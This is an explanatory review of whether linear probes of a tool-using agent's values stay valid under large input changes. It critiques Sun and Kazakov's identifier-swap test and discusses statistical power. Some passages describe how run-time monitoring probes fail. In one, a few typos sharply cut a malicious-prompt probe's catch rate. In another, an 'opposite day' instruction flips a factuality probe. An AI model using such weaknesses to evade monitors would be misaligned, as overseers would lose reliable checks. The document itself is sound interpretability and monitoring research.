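# Do linear probes of an agent's values stay valid under large input changes, and how is invariance tested?

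## What a probe of an agent's values reads, and what invariance means

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers use probes to monitor models at run time, for instance to flag malicious prompts, and researchers use them to find out what information a model carries internally. In both uses, the probe is trained on one set of inputs and then applied to others. The question here is whether probes that track values in tool-using agents stay accurate when the input changes a great deal, and how to test this.

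A tool-using agent is a language model that can call outside functions, read what they return and decide what to do next. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that she ordered a lamp in the wrong colour. The agent calls a function that finds her account and returns a user ID. It passes this ID to a second function, which returns her order, and then passes the order's ID to a third, which changes the colour. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) studies an agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark where most episodes follow this pattern of finding the user, fetching the order and changing or cancelling it.

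### From activations to a score

A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each token (a word or piece of a word) there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the update as

r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾

where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the stream at layer l and Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is that layer's output. In Qwen3-32B, the model that Sun and Kazakov used, there are 64 layers and the vector has 5,120 entries. Most probes read this vector at one or a few chosen tokens.

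Call the activation for an input x h(x). A logistic probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b  
p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that p(x) is high for examples with the property and low for examples without it. It minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The language model stays frozen. Sun and Kazakov labelled a pair of tool calls 1 if the output of the earlier call supplied an argument of the later one, as the order lookup does for the colour change. They had 1,129 pairs from 105 episodes, 286 of them labelled 1, and they scored each episode with a probe that had not been trained on it.

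The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Sun and Kazakov's probe reached 0.869. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards but still carries information about them. At the model's input layer, they got 0.205, which becomes 0.795 when the sign of the scores is flipped. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their absolute size.

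When the property is a quantity, the probe is a regression that predicts it directly as w · h(x) + b. Researchers usually report how well these predictions correlate with the true numbers.

### Three things called "value"

The lamp episode contains three different things that the literature calls a value.

The order ID is a data value, a concrete item that one call returns and a later call uses. Sun and Kazakov's probe reads whether something passes from one call to another, not the ID itself, so changing the ID should not change the probe's output.

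In reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), an action value is the expected future outcome of taking a given action in a given state. Once the agent has fetched the order, it could change the colour, cancel the order or look up the account again, and some of these actions are likely to turn out better than others. The transcript doesn't contain action values, so experimenters have to construct them. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates them in a simulated web shop by having the model continue 40 times from each candidate click and averaging the rewards. These values depend on the model's own later behaviour as well as on the shop, so a less skilled model has lower action values than a more skilled one facing the same page.

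A preference is what a model tends to choose when offered alternatives, in this case whether it would amend an order if it could do another job instead. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of tasks and recorded which one they picked. They then gave each task a utility, a number fitted to best account for the choices, and trained a regression probe to predict the utilities from activations. They wanted an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context (in their example, that ice cream is good), rather than a descriptive one (that ice cream is cold).

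These can diverge within a single episode. A model might prefer writing stories to amending orders, and still carry accurate information about which call would amend this order best. The changes that a probe should ignore differ as well:

| Meaning of "value" | In the lamp episode | Should leave the reading alone | Should move the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data value (probe of whether it passes between calls) | The order ID | A different valid ID in the same place | A later call that no longer uses the ID |
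| Action value | How well things turn out if the agent changes the colour now | A reworded greeting from the customer | News that the lamp has already shipped |
| Preference | Whether the model would pick this job over another | A typo in the description of the job | An instruction that changes what the model picks |

### Invariance and sensitivity

Let T be a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input, and let v(x) be the property that the probe should track. Suppose that T leaves the property alone, so that v(T(x)) = v(x). The probe is invariant to T, within a margin δ, if

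|s(T(x)) − s(x)| ≤ δ

for the inputs in question. Experimenters often test something weaker, that the average of s(T(x)) − s(x) is near zero. The average can be zero while individual readings swing up and down by large amounts, and a monitor that has to judge one episode at a time gets no comfort from it.

Sensitivity is defined for a different perturbation, U, which changes the property. The probe is sensitive to U if s(U(x)) − s(x) has the same sign as v(U(x)) − v(x) and is large enough to matter.

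Invariance alone does not make a probe useful. If w is zero, the score is b for every input, so the probe is invariant to every perturbation (δ = 0) but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. A test of invariance therefore needs a positive control, a perturbation that should change the score. Sun and Kazakov included one when they swapped identifiers, and they detected no shift in their probe's output. How much such a non-detection can show depends on the test's statistical power and on a margin fixed in advance.

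Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give both notions an exact form for brain recordings, and it carries over to probes. Write r for the reading, v for the target property and n for some other feature of the input. H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and I for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Then

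sensitivity = I(v; r) / H(v)  
invariance = 1 − I(n; r | v) / H(r | v)

A sensitivity of 1 means that the property can be determined from the reading without error. An invariance of 1 means that, once the property is known, the other feature explains nothing more about the reading. The constant probe has a sensitivity of 0. Its invariance is undefined (0/0) because its reading has no variation to explain, although it meets the verbal definition of invariance, since its reading does not depend on n.

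The condition "given v" matters because a correct signal for v can still vary with other features that correlate with v. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe, a genuine ripeness signal will vary with colour too, so the test is whether colour still makes a difference among equally ripe apples. Similarly, if a customer's order ID is swapped for another valid one, the new ID may belong to an order that has already shipped and can't be recoloured. In that case the value of the next action has fallen, and an action-value probe would be wrong if its reading stayed the same. The same swap is a fair test of invariance for a probe of call dependencies, since the later call still uses whatever ID the earlier one returned.

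Real networks can also be too invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that deep networks ignore a wide range of changes that matter to their task, as well as reacting to changes that don't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that training networks not to react to irrelevant changes can make them ignore more of the relevant ones. When they altered images slightly, but enough to change the labels humans gave, models with proofs of robustness still gave the original labels. Training a probe to ignore more kinds of variation is likely to carry the same risk.

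### An unmoved reading, an accurate probe, an unchanged representation

Three claims are easy to run together: that a probe's reading does not move, that its accuracy does not fall, and that the model's underlying representation does not change. One line of algebra separates them. For a linear probe,

s(T(x)) − s(x) = w · (h(T(x)) − h(x))

so the reading registers only the part of the activation's movement that lies along w. If the activation does not move, neither does the reading, and if the property has not changed either, accuracy stays where it was. None of this works in reverse. In a space of 5,120 dimensions a perturbation can push the activation a long way at right angles to w, and the probe will show nothing. An unmoved reading is therefore weak evidence that the representation has stayed the same.

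A probe's readings can shift even when its accuracy stays steady. If a perturbation adds the same amount to every score, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC is identical, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold now fires too often or too rarely. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found a related problem in vision models. They trained probes to read the positions of objects in one drawing style and applied them to another. The readings still correlated with the true positions, at 0.65 on average, but their scale was so far off that R², which penalises errors of size as well as of order, fell as low as −58.8. A small loss of AUROC can also hide a larger drop in detection at the false-alarm rate a monitor uses. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a few ordinary typos lowered the AUROC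 of a malicious-prompt probe only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but reduced the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 97.4% to 85.4%.

A change in a probe's readings is also hard to interpret. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly, the probe's readings flipped. The probe had failed as a measure of factuality, but the researchers thought it plausible that it had always tracked which answer counted as correct behaviour, which is ordinarily the factual one, rather than factuality itself. If so, the probe was still tracking the same thing after the flip, and they had mislabelled it.

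### What counts as a large change

A "large" change to the input can be one that alters many characters, greatly alters the meaning, or greatly shifts the model's activations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives measures for the first two. Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Semantic distance is based on the angle between vector representations of the two texts. For activations, one can measure the length of h(T(x)) − h(x) or the angle between h(x) and h(T(x)).

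The size of a text edit, its effect on meaning and its effect on the model's activations can differ widely. Deleting "do not" from "do not cancel my order" removes only two words but reverses the request. Rewording the customer's whole message can change nearly every character while leaving the request the same. The typos that David and colleagues introduced kept the user's intent intact but rotated the activation at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that rotation remained, so the size of an activation shift also depends on where the probe reads.

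A small experiment in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) hints that how much an edit changes a text's meaning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's response. The experiment measured how far edits moved the model's next-word predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. Putting text in title case gave an average of 2.88, while replacing a word with its opposite gave 0.21 and changing a number gave 0.03. The samples were tiny (five pairs for title case, two for each of the others), and the experiment measured outputs rather than activations, so the results show only that an edit that preserves meaning can move predictions more than one that changes it.

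When a probe stays valid under a "large" input change, the change is large in a particular sense, such as the number of characters edited or the effect on meaning. For example, swapping one order ID for another changes only a few characters, but it may change the meaning decisively or not at all, depending on which order the new ID refers to.

### Why decoding a property is not enough

High accuracy shows that a property is decodable, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations with a linear formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a probe may succeed by picking up a feature that merely accompanies the target. In Sun and Kazakov's data, five numbers describing where the two calls fell in the episode were enough for an AUROC of 0.792, without any access to the model. The full probe reached 0.869, so call order alone could account for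 much of its success. A probe that relies on such a stand-in will pass any invariance test that preserves the correlation between the stand-in and the target, but a large change to the input may well break that correlation.

In a control task, a standard safeguard described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), researchers assign labels at random and check that the probe cannot learn them as well as the real ones. Sun and Kazakov shuffled their labels 500 times, and the probe never scored above 0.565. This rules out memorisation by the probe but does not show that the model uses the property.

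To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the activations and watch the behaviour. When Sun and Kazakov replaced the activations at one call with those from another episode, their probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly, but the agent's next call never moved toward the other episode's. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a truth probe using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

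A successful probe does not establish that the model linearly represents the property, in the sense that the property accounts for a main direction of variation in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two hidden coordinates and found that a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations and 99% in those of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, yet the probe did equally well on both. The probe ignored the rest of the variation in the random network, which may govern what happens on unfamiliar inputs.

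Saurez and colleagues make the case for optimism. A transformer passes information along through linear maps, they argue, so any feature that it communicates this way must keep to a subspace that is the same in every context. In the simplest case the activation is

h = α d + η

where the direction d never changes, the magnitude α varies with context, and η holds everything else, at right angles to d. If this is right, a probe that has found d has found something durable. But the premise does much of the work, since the theorem covers only features that one fixed linear formula already recovers in all contexts, which is what a sceptic about large input changes would dispute. The reading is also less secure than the direction. Put the decomposition into the probe's formula and the score is α(w · d) + w · η + b. It moves whenever the context changes α, and, unless w points exactly along d, it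 can move with unrelated features in η as well.

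## The identifier-swap test on a customer-service agent

Sun and Kazakov tested whether their probe depends on particular IDs by changing one ID in a tool's result, letting the retail agent continue, and comparing the probe's output before and after. They detected no shift, whereas blanking out a tool's whole result seemed to produce a large one. They concluded that the probe tracks which tool calls use the results of earlier ones, rather than the IDs passed between them. The evidence that the probe can decode these links is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that its output doesn't depend on the IDs, mainly because the two effect sizes being compared measure different things.

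### How Sun and Kazakov labelled the links

They started with 120 retail tasks, kept the 105 runs with at least two tool calls, and paired each call with every later call in the same run. They counted a pair as a link if the text returned by the earlier call and the arguments of the later call shared a string of four or more characters.

Two calls can share four characters of text by accident, so Sun and Kazakov also tried a stricter rule, which accepts a link only if a complete ID from the earlier result reappears as an ID argument in the later call. This rule removed 102 of the text match's 414 links and added none. On the strict labels, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.947, while the AUROC for call order alone fell from 0.792 to 0.658. Accidental overlaps are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's success. However, the count of 414 is inconsistent with the main analysis, where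 the text match gives 286 links among the same 1,129 pairs.

Both rules identify a dependency only when a call reuses a value from an earlier result. They miss calls that the agent makes because an earlier search returned nothing, and calls whose argument is a total calculated from an earlier result. Reuse also doesn't prove that the agent relied on a particular earlier call. If two earlier results contain the customer's user ID, the rules link both to the call that uses it, although the agent may have needed only one.

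In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) studies dependency graphs from six collections of agent runs and points out that no such collection has true labels of reliance at scale. Zhao used the graphs to predict which runs would fail and got an AUROC of 0.665 on τ-bench. Shuffled graphs, which kept the number of earlier steps that each step depended on but changed which ones, got 0.654, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhao's rule for drawing links on τ-bench was cruder than Sun and Kazakov's, so this result isn't direct evidence against their labels, but it shows that a graph can look informative when only the number of links matters.

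### What the probe adds to call order

For each call, Sun and Kazakov took the residual stream at the token right after the call ends and averaged it over seven layers. Joining the averages for two calls gives the probe 10,240 inputs per pair, about nine times the number of training pairs. With that many inputs, a regression can fit almost any training labels, which is why they penalised large weights heavily and why the label-shuffling control matters. The probes trained on shuffled labels all did poorly on held-out runs, so the probe trained on the real labels had learned a pattern that carries over from run to run.

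That pattern could still be call order, which predicts the links fairly well by itself. The probe beat position alone by 0.0775 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.127). A stronger baseline combined position with tool names and the text overlap between results and arguments. It scored 0.830 without access to activations, and the probe beat it by 0.039 (0.012 to 0.063). Sun and Kazakov also trained a probe on activations from the same model with random weights. That probe scored 0.738, less than position alone, so the original probe's advantage depends on something the model learned in training.

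These baselines would also pass the swap test. Swapping IDs doesn't change a call's position, and it preserves the overlap between a result and a later argument, provided that the agent copies the new ID as it would have copied the old one. A stable reading is therefore good evidence that the probe isn't recognising particular IDs, but it doesn't show whether the probe reads a general record of dependency or a record of call order or copied text.

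Sun and Kazakov got similar accuracy with two more random seeds, another model (Llama-3.3-70B), and further benchmarks of multi-step tool use, training a new probe for each setting. When they applied the retail probe to airline tasks without retraining, its AUROC was 0.668 (interval 0.272 to 0.903). That test had only 16 runs and 14 links, too few to show whether the probe transfers to a new domain.

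### Changing one identifier

The swap test had four steps:

1. Take the middle tool call of a finished run and pick an ID in what it returned.
2. Change that ID, keep everything before it the same, and let the agent continue from there.
3. Record the activations again and apply the probe to every pair of calls. The links that it reports form a decoded graph.
4. Count the links on which the decoded graph disagrees with a reference graph for the task, do the same for the original run, and compare the two counts.

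Of the 120 runs, 103 had at least two tool calls in both versions. The median decoded graph disagreed with the reference on one link both before and after the swap. The mean disagreement rose by 0.155 links, an effect size d of 0.06 (95% interval −0.13 to +0.25). A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases, gave p = 0.11.

Only 32 of the 120 changes were to an ID that a later step used, so in most runs there was little for the probe to react to. In the others, the agent's plan didn't use the changed ID or the agent recovered by making another call. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that this leaves at most 32 informative runs, too few to detect anything but a fairly large effect.

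The test is also less sensitive because the probe reads each call at the token right after the call ends, before its result arrives. A changed result can therefore affect only the readings at later calls. If the swap changes the result of the fifth of ten calls, 10 of the 45 pairs of calls use only readings taken before that result arrives, so they cannot change. The decoded graph also records only whether each score crosses a threshold, so a swap could move many scores closer to the threshold without changing any links.

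Individual runs also changed much more than the average did. Since d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, a mean of 0.155 and a d of 0.06 imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 links, which is large when the typical graph is only one link away from the reference. Some runs moved well away from the reference and others moved well towards it. The changes may also be lopsided. A paired t-test with d = 0.06 and 103 pairs would give a p of about 0.54, far higher than the Wilcoxon test's 0.11. The Wilcoxon test gives less weight to extreme values, so the gap could arise if many runs moved slightly further from the reference and a few moved much closer.

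### The emptied result

As a positive control, Sun and Kazakov replaced the middle call's whole result with an empty one in each of the 105 usable runs and again let the agent continue. They had registered their predictions beforehand. An agent that asks for an order and gets nothing back has to try something else, so the links between its calls should change. They report d = 0.87 for this perturbation, with p = 1.18 × 10⁻¹¹.

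They base their argument on a contrast, not on the null result from the swap. The probe's output moved a lot when they disrupted the episode's structure and hardly at all when they changed an ID. They accept that a d of 0.06 is uninformative about small effects, and that they have not tested high-magnitude changes to values. The contrast would be a reasonable argument, even with only 32 informative runs, if the two numbers were on the same scale.

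The d values of 0.06 for the swap and 0.87 for the emptied result are not on the same scale. The first compares the decoded graph's distance from the reference graph before and after the swap. The second is based on the distance between the clean and perturbed decoded graphs. The emptied result has a d of 0.00 in the appendix, where it is also scored by distance from the reference.

| Perturbation | Change in distance from the reference graph (d) | Distance between the clean and perturbed graphs (d) |
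|---|---|---|
| One ID changed | 0.06 | None given in the appendix |
| Whole result emptied | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lamp episode shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the reference graph has two links, from the account lookup to the order lookup and from the order lookup to the colour change. On the clean run, the probe decodes both, plus a false link from the account lookup to the colour change, which is one error. After a perturbation, it decodes only the link from the account lookup to the order lookup, which is also one error. The distance from the reference hasn't changed, but the two decoded graphs differ by two links.

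Sun and Kazakov explain the 0.00 by saying that an empty result doesn't change the task or its reference graph, so they would expect the distance between the decoded graph and the reference to stay the same. But a swapped ID doesn't change the reference graph either. The swap scored close to zero on a measure that didn't detect the positive control, so its low score is very weak evidence of invariance.

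The swap would probably not score zero on the other measure. When two runs have the same number of calls, the distance between their decoded graphs must be at least as large as the difference between their distances from the reference. Those differences had a standard deviation of about 2.6 links, so some graphs must have changed a good deal, unless most of the variation comes from runs that became longer or shorter. Sun and Kazakov make the right comparison in four example runs, where the decoded graph looks the same before and after the swap, but four chosen examples don't show that this holds for all 103 runs.

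### What a clean rerun would have shown

The two measures also respond differently to chance. Suppose neither perturbation affected the model, and each rerun differed slightly from the original at random. The distance from the reference would rise in some runs and fall in others, so its average change would be near zero. The distance between two decoded graphs can never be negative, so any variation would make its average positive. Chance alone would therefore produce a d near 0 for the swap and a clearly positive d for the emptied result, which is the contrast Sun and Kazakov found.

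Even the size of the second figure is compatible with chance. If links flipped at random and independently, averaging 0.75 per run, 53% of the decoded graphs would differ from the originals, the median change would be one link and d would be 0.87. Sun and Kazakov report the same three numbers for the runs in which they emptied the result. The tiny p-value doesn't rule out chance, because the Wilcoxon test only checks whether the distances are zero. About 55 runs had a positive distance and none could have a negative one, so the p-value would be around 10⁻¹⁰ or lower whatever had caused the differences.

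The 0.87 may still not be due to chance, because an empty result is a serious disruption that would probably change the agent's behavior. But to measure the effect of the empty result, Sun and Kazakov needed to know how much the decoded graph changes when the input is unchanged. They could have found out by rerunning the clean episodes from the same point with new random seeds. If about half of the clean reruns had also differed from their originals, the 0.87 would not be evidence that the empty result had an effect. If hardly any had, most of the 0.87 would be a real effect, and they could then have scored the swap in the same way.

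Some variation is to be expected because the agent chose its words by random sampling, at a temperature of 0.6 (at 0, it would always take the most likely next token). Sun and Kazakov used the same random seeds for the clean and perturbed runs, but this keeps the runs matched only while their texts are identical. Once an ID has changed, the model's probabilities shift slightly, so the same random number can select a different word, and the texts then diverge. The agent completed 15 of 120 tasks in the clean runs and 22 after the swap. This difference is not statistically significant, and a wrong ID is unlikely to improve the agent's service, so random variation probably explains it.

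Identical runs can also differ in other agents. On τ-bench and another benchmark, GAIA, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents reliably choose similar kinds of action across runs but vary the order. Sun and Kazakov's decoded graphs identify calls by their order, so a harmless reordering could change the graph. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem for long tasks. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations twice each at temperature 0, and between 5 and 18 of the 50 tasks changed from solved to unsolved or back. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes earlier work on coding agents in which repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

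A plain rerun may also be too lenient a comparison. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on short tool-calling problems at temperature 0. Reruns were almost deterministic, with at most 2.7% of the problems ever flipping between right and wrong. When they made trivial changes to the prompt, such as collapsing its whitespace or putting labels around the request, average accuracy barely moved, but results on individual problems varied 11 to 58 times as much as between reruns. The fair baseline for an ID swap is therefore an equally small edit that couldn't matter to the task. Without that baseline, even a clear shift after a swap might only reflect the model's general sensitivity to edits.

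### How large the swap was

Sun and Kazakov describe the swap in two ways in the same appendix. They first describe replacing the ID with another valid one, drawn at random from the same database table. A few lines later, they describe finding an ID that a later step should use and altering two or three of its characters.

Replacing a user ID with another customer's valid ID is quite different from changing two or three of its characters. For example, another customer's valid ID may have almost no characters in common with "yusuf_rossi_9620", a user ID in the paper's data, but the agent's next lookup would succeed and return a stranger's account with different orders. An ID with two or three characters changed would look nearly the same but would probably match nothing in the database, so the next lookup would fail and the agent would have to find another way forward. That fits the paper's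 remark that the agent sometimes "recovers via a fallback call", although an agent might also recover after noticing that it has the wrong customer's account.

If the swap uses another valid ID, the links stay the same, and a good probe's reading should too. If it uses a broken ID, the agent may have to get a working one elsewhere, such as by asking the customer again. The later call would then no longer depend on the result that Sun and Kazakov altered, so a good probe's reading should change, and the swap would partly test sensitivity.

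It is also unclear how large a change the probe withstood, if it withstood one. If the test flipped characters in an ID, it changed two or three characters in a transcript that may run to thousands. If it swapped in a valid ID, the edit could be a dozen characters or more, and it could change the content of every later result. Sun and Kazakov don't report how far either kind of swap moved the activations. Both are much smaller changes than replacing every ID in the episode or changing IDs into a format that the model has not seen.

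### The repeat with fixed actions

Sun and Kazakov repeated the comparison on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step function calls, using teacher forcing. They fed the model the benchmark's correct sequence of calls and results, and recorded its activations at each point where it would otherwise have chosen what to do. Over 185 pairs, changing values gave d = 0.018, compared with 0.702 for changing the structure.

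Replaying the same text deals with random variation. The model doesn't choose any actions, so there is no sampling, and two clean replays should give almost identical activations. A perturbation can't make the model act differently or change the number of calls. Any shift in the probe's output must therefore come from the change to the input, which makes the 0.702 much better evidence of sensitivity than the retail agent's 0.87.

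The repeat may not fix the mismatch of measures. If the 0.018 for values is a change in distance from a reference graph and the 0.702 for structure is a distance between decoded graphs, the contrast is still flawed, because errors that appear and errors that disappear would cancel out in the first figure but add up in the second. A valid contrast would score both perturbations on the same measure.

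Keeping the agent's actions fixed can break the link between a lookup and the call that uses its result. Suppose a lookup returns an order ID, the next call uses it, and the experimenter changes the ID in the result. In a strict replay, the next call keeps its original argument, so it now contains an ID that the lookup never returned. Under Sun and Kazakov's labelling rules, the link no longer exists, and an accurate probe should stop detecting it. To test invariance, the experimenter has to change the ID in the later call as well. A near-zero effect would count in the probe's favour if both IDs changed together, but against it if only the result changed.

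Stability is also easier to achieve on ComplexFuncBench, because call order is a better guide to dependencies there than on the retail tasks. For indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, position alone reached an AUROC of 0.872, and the probe added only 0.060 to that. A replay with a changed value keeps every call in its place, so whatever the probe gets from call order stays the same. The model is also reading someone else's actions, so the repeat tests how it represents a finished transcript. An agent that has to act on a strange ID may process it differently. Like the original test, the repeat includes no high-magnitude changes to values, so it doesn't show whether the probe stays valid under them.

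### The October follow-up

In October 2026, Sun and Kazakov returned to tool-using models in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*. They asked a different question, whether a model will use edited information in other decisions after its activations are edited so that it gives a desired answer. The paper cites the first version of the May study for its decoding and patching results. It does not revisit the swap test, but its new experiments include two controls that the swap test lacked.

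They gave Qwen3.5-27B two permission profiles and a list of services, and asked whether a particular service was allowed. They then edited the activations for one profile's permissions and varied which profile was active. The edit should have changed the answer only when the edited profile was active. In a secondary comparison at layer 15, it correctly changed 50 of 64 answers when that profile was active and spoiled only 1 of 64 when it was not. At layer 31, which they had chosen in advance as the main test, the edit barely worked, raising the number of correctly changed answers from 1 to 8 out of 512. Still, the design separates two cases that the May test pooled, which were 32 swaps of an ID that mattered later and 88 swaps of one that did not.

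The other control was a clean-against-clean comparison, in which Sun and Kazakov replaced a stretch of activations with an exact copy of itself. All 4,096 outputs matched the originals token for token, so any change after a real edit had to come from the edit. Both experiments measured the model's answers, not a probe's readings, so the results don't fix the problems with the evidence from May.

The follow-up also gives a reason to be careful about claims that activations represent something more general than an ID. Sun and Kazakov trained vectors that, when added to the activations, made the model pick the service that a different set of rules would favour. With one set of training examples, correct choices rose from 35 to 119 out of 128. When they kept the same IDs but reassigned the prices and requirements among them, the benefit disappeared. The model made 30 correct choices with the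 vector, compared to 37 without it, and picked the ID that had been correct in training 33 times, up from 6. Only this reassignment revealed that the vector had largely steered the model towards particular IDs rather than towards whichever service the rules favoured.

They also trained a logistic probe to read whether a service was eligible. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on eligible and on ineligible services) was 0.933. They then tested it on pairs of cases in which a change in the governing condition reversed the right answer. A probe that ignored the condition would give the same answer twice and so never get both cases right. The probe got both right in 217 of 256 pairs for permission rules, but in only 30 of 96 for rules about time. It therefore usually failed to follow changes in the time rules, which its overall accuracy didn't reveal. They warn that good performance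 on ordinary activations doesn't guarantee that such a probe stays valid after a large change to the residual stream.

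## What a null result in an invariance test can show

Sun and Kazakov's ID swap shifted the decoded graphs by a d of only 0.06, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The p-value doesn't show whether the swap had no effect or had one that couldn't be detected with 103 noisy pairs of runs. It is the probability of data at least this extreme if the true effect were zero, so a large p-value means only that zero is compatible with the data. The 95% interval for d runs from −0.13 to 0.25, so many other values are compatible too.

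People often read a null result as showing that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, found 108 articles in one journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the entire population. But researchers can work out how large an effect their test would probably have detected, or test whether the effect is smaller than some stated size.

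### How large an effect a test can detect

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose a study has n independent pairs, and the differences within pairs have a true mean μ and standard deviation σ. The effect size is then d = μ/σ. Across repeated studies, the average difference would have a standard deviation of σ/√n. Dividing the average difference by σ/√n gives a test statistic, z, which has mean d√n and standard deviation 1.

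A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a result as significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For z to exceed 1.96 in 80% of studies, its centre has to be 0.84 above that cut-off, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore

d√n = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80  
n ≈ 7.85 / d²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. With the 32 pairs in which the swap changed an ID used later, a study has 80% power to detect an effect size (d) of about 0.50. With 103 pairs it can detect about 0.28, and with the 185 pairs of the fixed-action replay, about 0.21. Detecting a d of 0.1 would take about 785 pairs. Sun and Kazakov report the 0.50 figure, and the others are calculated from their sample sizes. The calculations use a formula for a t-test. Their Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more pairs if the differences are normally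 distributed, but it can need fewer if a few differences are extreme.

Power also shows how strong a null result is as evidence. A study with 103 pairs would get a null result 95% of the time if the true d were zero and 47% of the time if it were 0.2. Because a null result is only about twice as likely with no effect, it is weak evidence against a d of 0.2. It is much stronger evidence against a d of 0.5, which a study of this size would almost never miss.

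After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate their study's power to detect the effect they observed. This adds nothing, because observed power is the p-value in another form. Whatever the sample size, a result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and a non-significant result has less. For the swap test, a d of 0.06 in 103 pairs gives an observed power of 9%, and converting the Wilcoxon test's p of 0.11 gives 36%. Power is informative when researchers calculate it for an effect they chose because it would matter, preferably before running the experiment. Once the data are in, the confidence interval shows which effects are still plausible.

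### Pairs with nothing to react to

These calculations treat all 103 pairs as equally informative, but most of them weren't. Only 32 of the 120 swaps, or 27%, changed an ID that a later step used. Call these pairs exposed. If the average shift among the other pairs is zero, the average over all pairs is only 27% of the average among the exposed ones. If the exposed pairs also vary about as much as the whole sample, then

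d (all pairs) ≈ 0.27 × d (exposed pairs)

The upper limit of 0.25 for all pairs is then consistent with an effect of about 0.94 among the exposed pairs. An effect that large would mean the probe is far from invariant.

This figure is a calculation from the published numbers, and it depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the one about variation. If the unexposed runs never changed at all, all the variation would come from the exposed runs, and the limit would fall to about 0.53 standard deviations. Measuring in wrong links instead of standard deviations avoids this assumption. The upper limit is then about 0.65 extra wrong links per run across all pairs, or about 2.5 per run among exposed runs. For comparison, the typical decoded graph has only one wrong link to begin with.

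It is also doubtful that the unexposed pairs had an average shift of zero. In some of Sun and Kazakov's 88 unexposed runs, the agent recovered by making another call, so the swap may well have changed what happened. If the decoded graphs got worse in those runs too, the limit for the exposed runs would be lower. Finally, the 27% share is for all 120 runs, but the analysis dropped 17 of them. The remaining 103 could include 15 to 32 exposed runs, which would put the limit between 0.8 and 1.7.

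On the same assumptions, including the unexposed pairs made the test less sensitive. With all 103 pairs, it has 80% power only if the effect among exposed pairs is about 1.0, whereas the 32 exposed pairs alone would give that power at an effect of 0.5. Adding unexposed pairs shrinks the average effect in proportion to the exposed share, but reduces the noise only in proportion to the square root of that share. Sun and Kazakov compare their d of 0.06, an average over all pairs, with a detectable effect of 0.50, which applies to exposed pairs. The comparable estimate for exposed pairs would be about 0.2, but they don't report the results of the exposed runs.

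Researchers who analyse exposed pairs separately should use the clean run to decide which pairs are exposed. A swap can change which IDs the agent later uses, so sorting pairs by what happened after the swap would partly sort them by the swap's effect.

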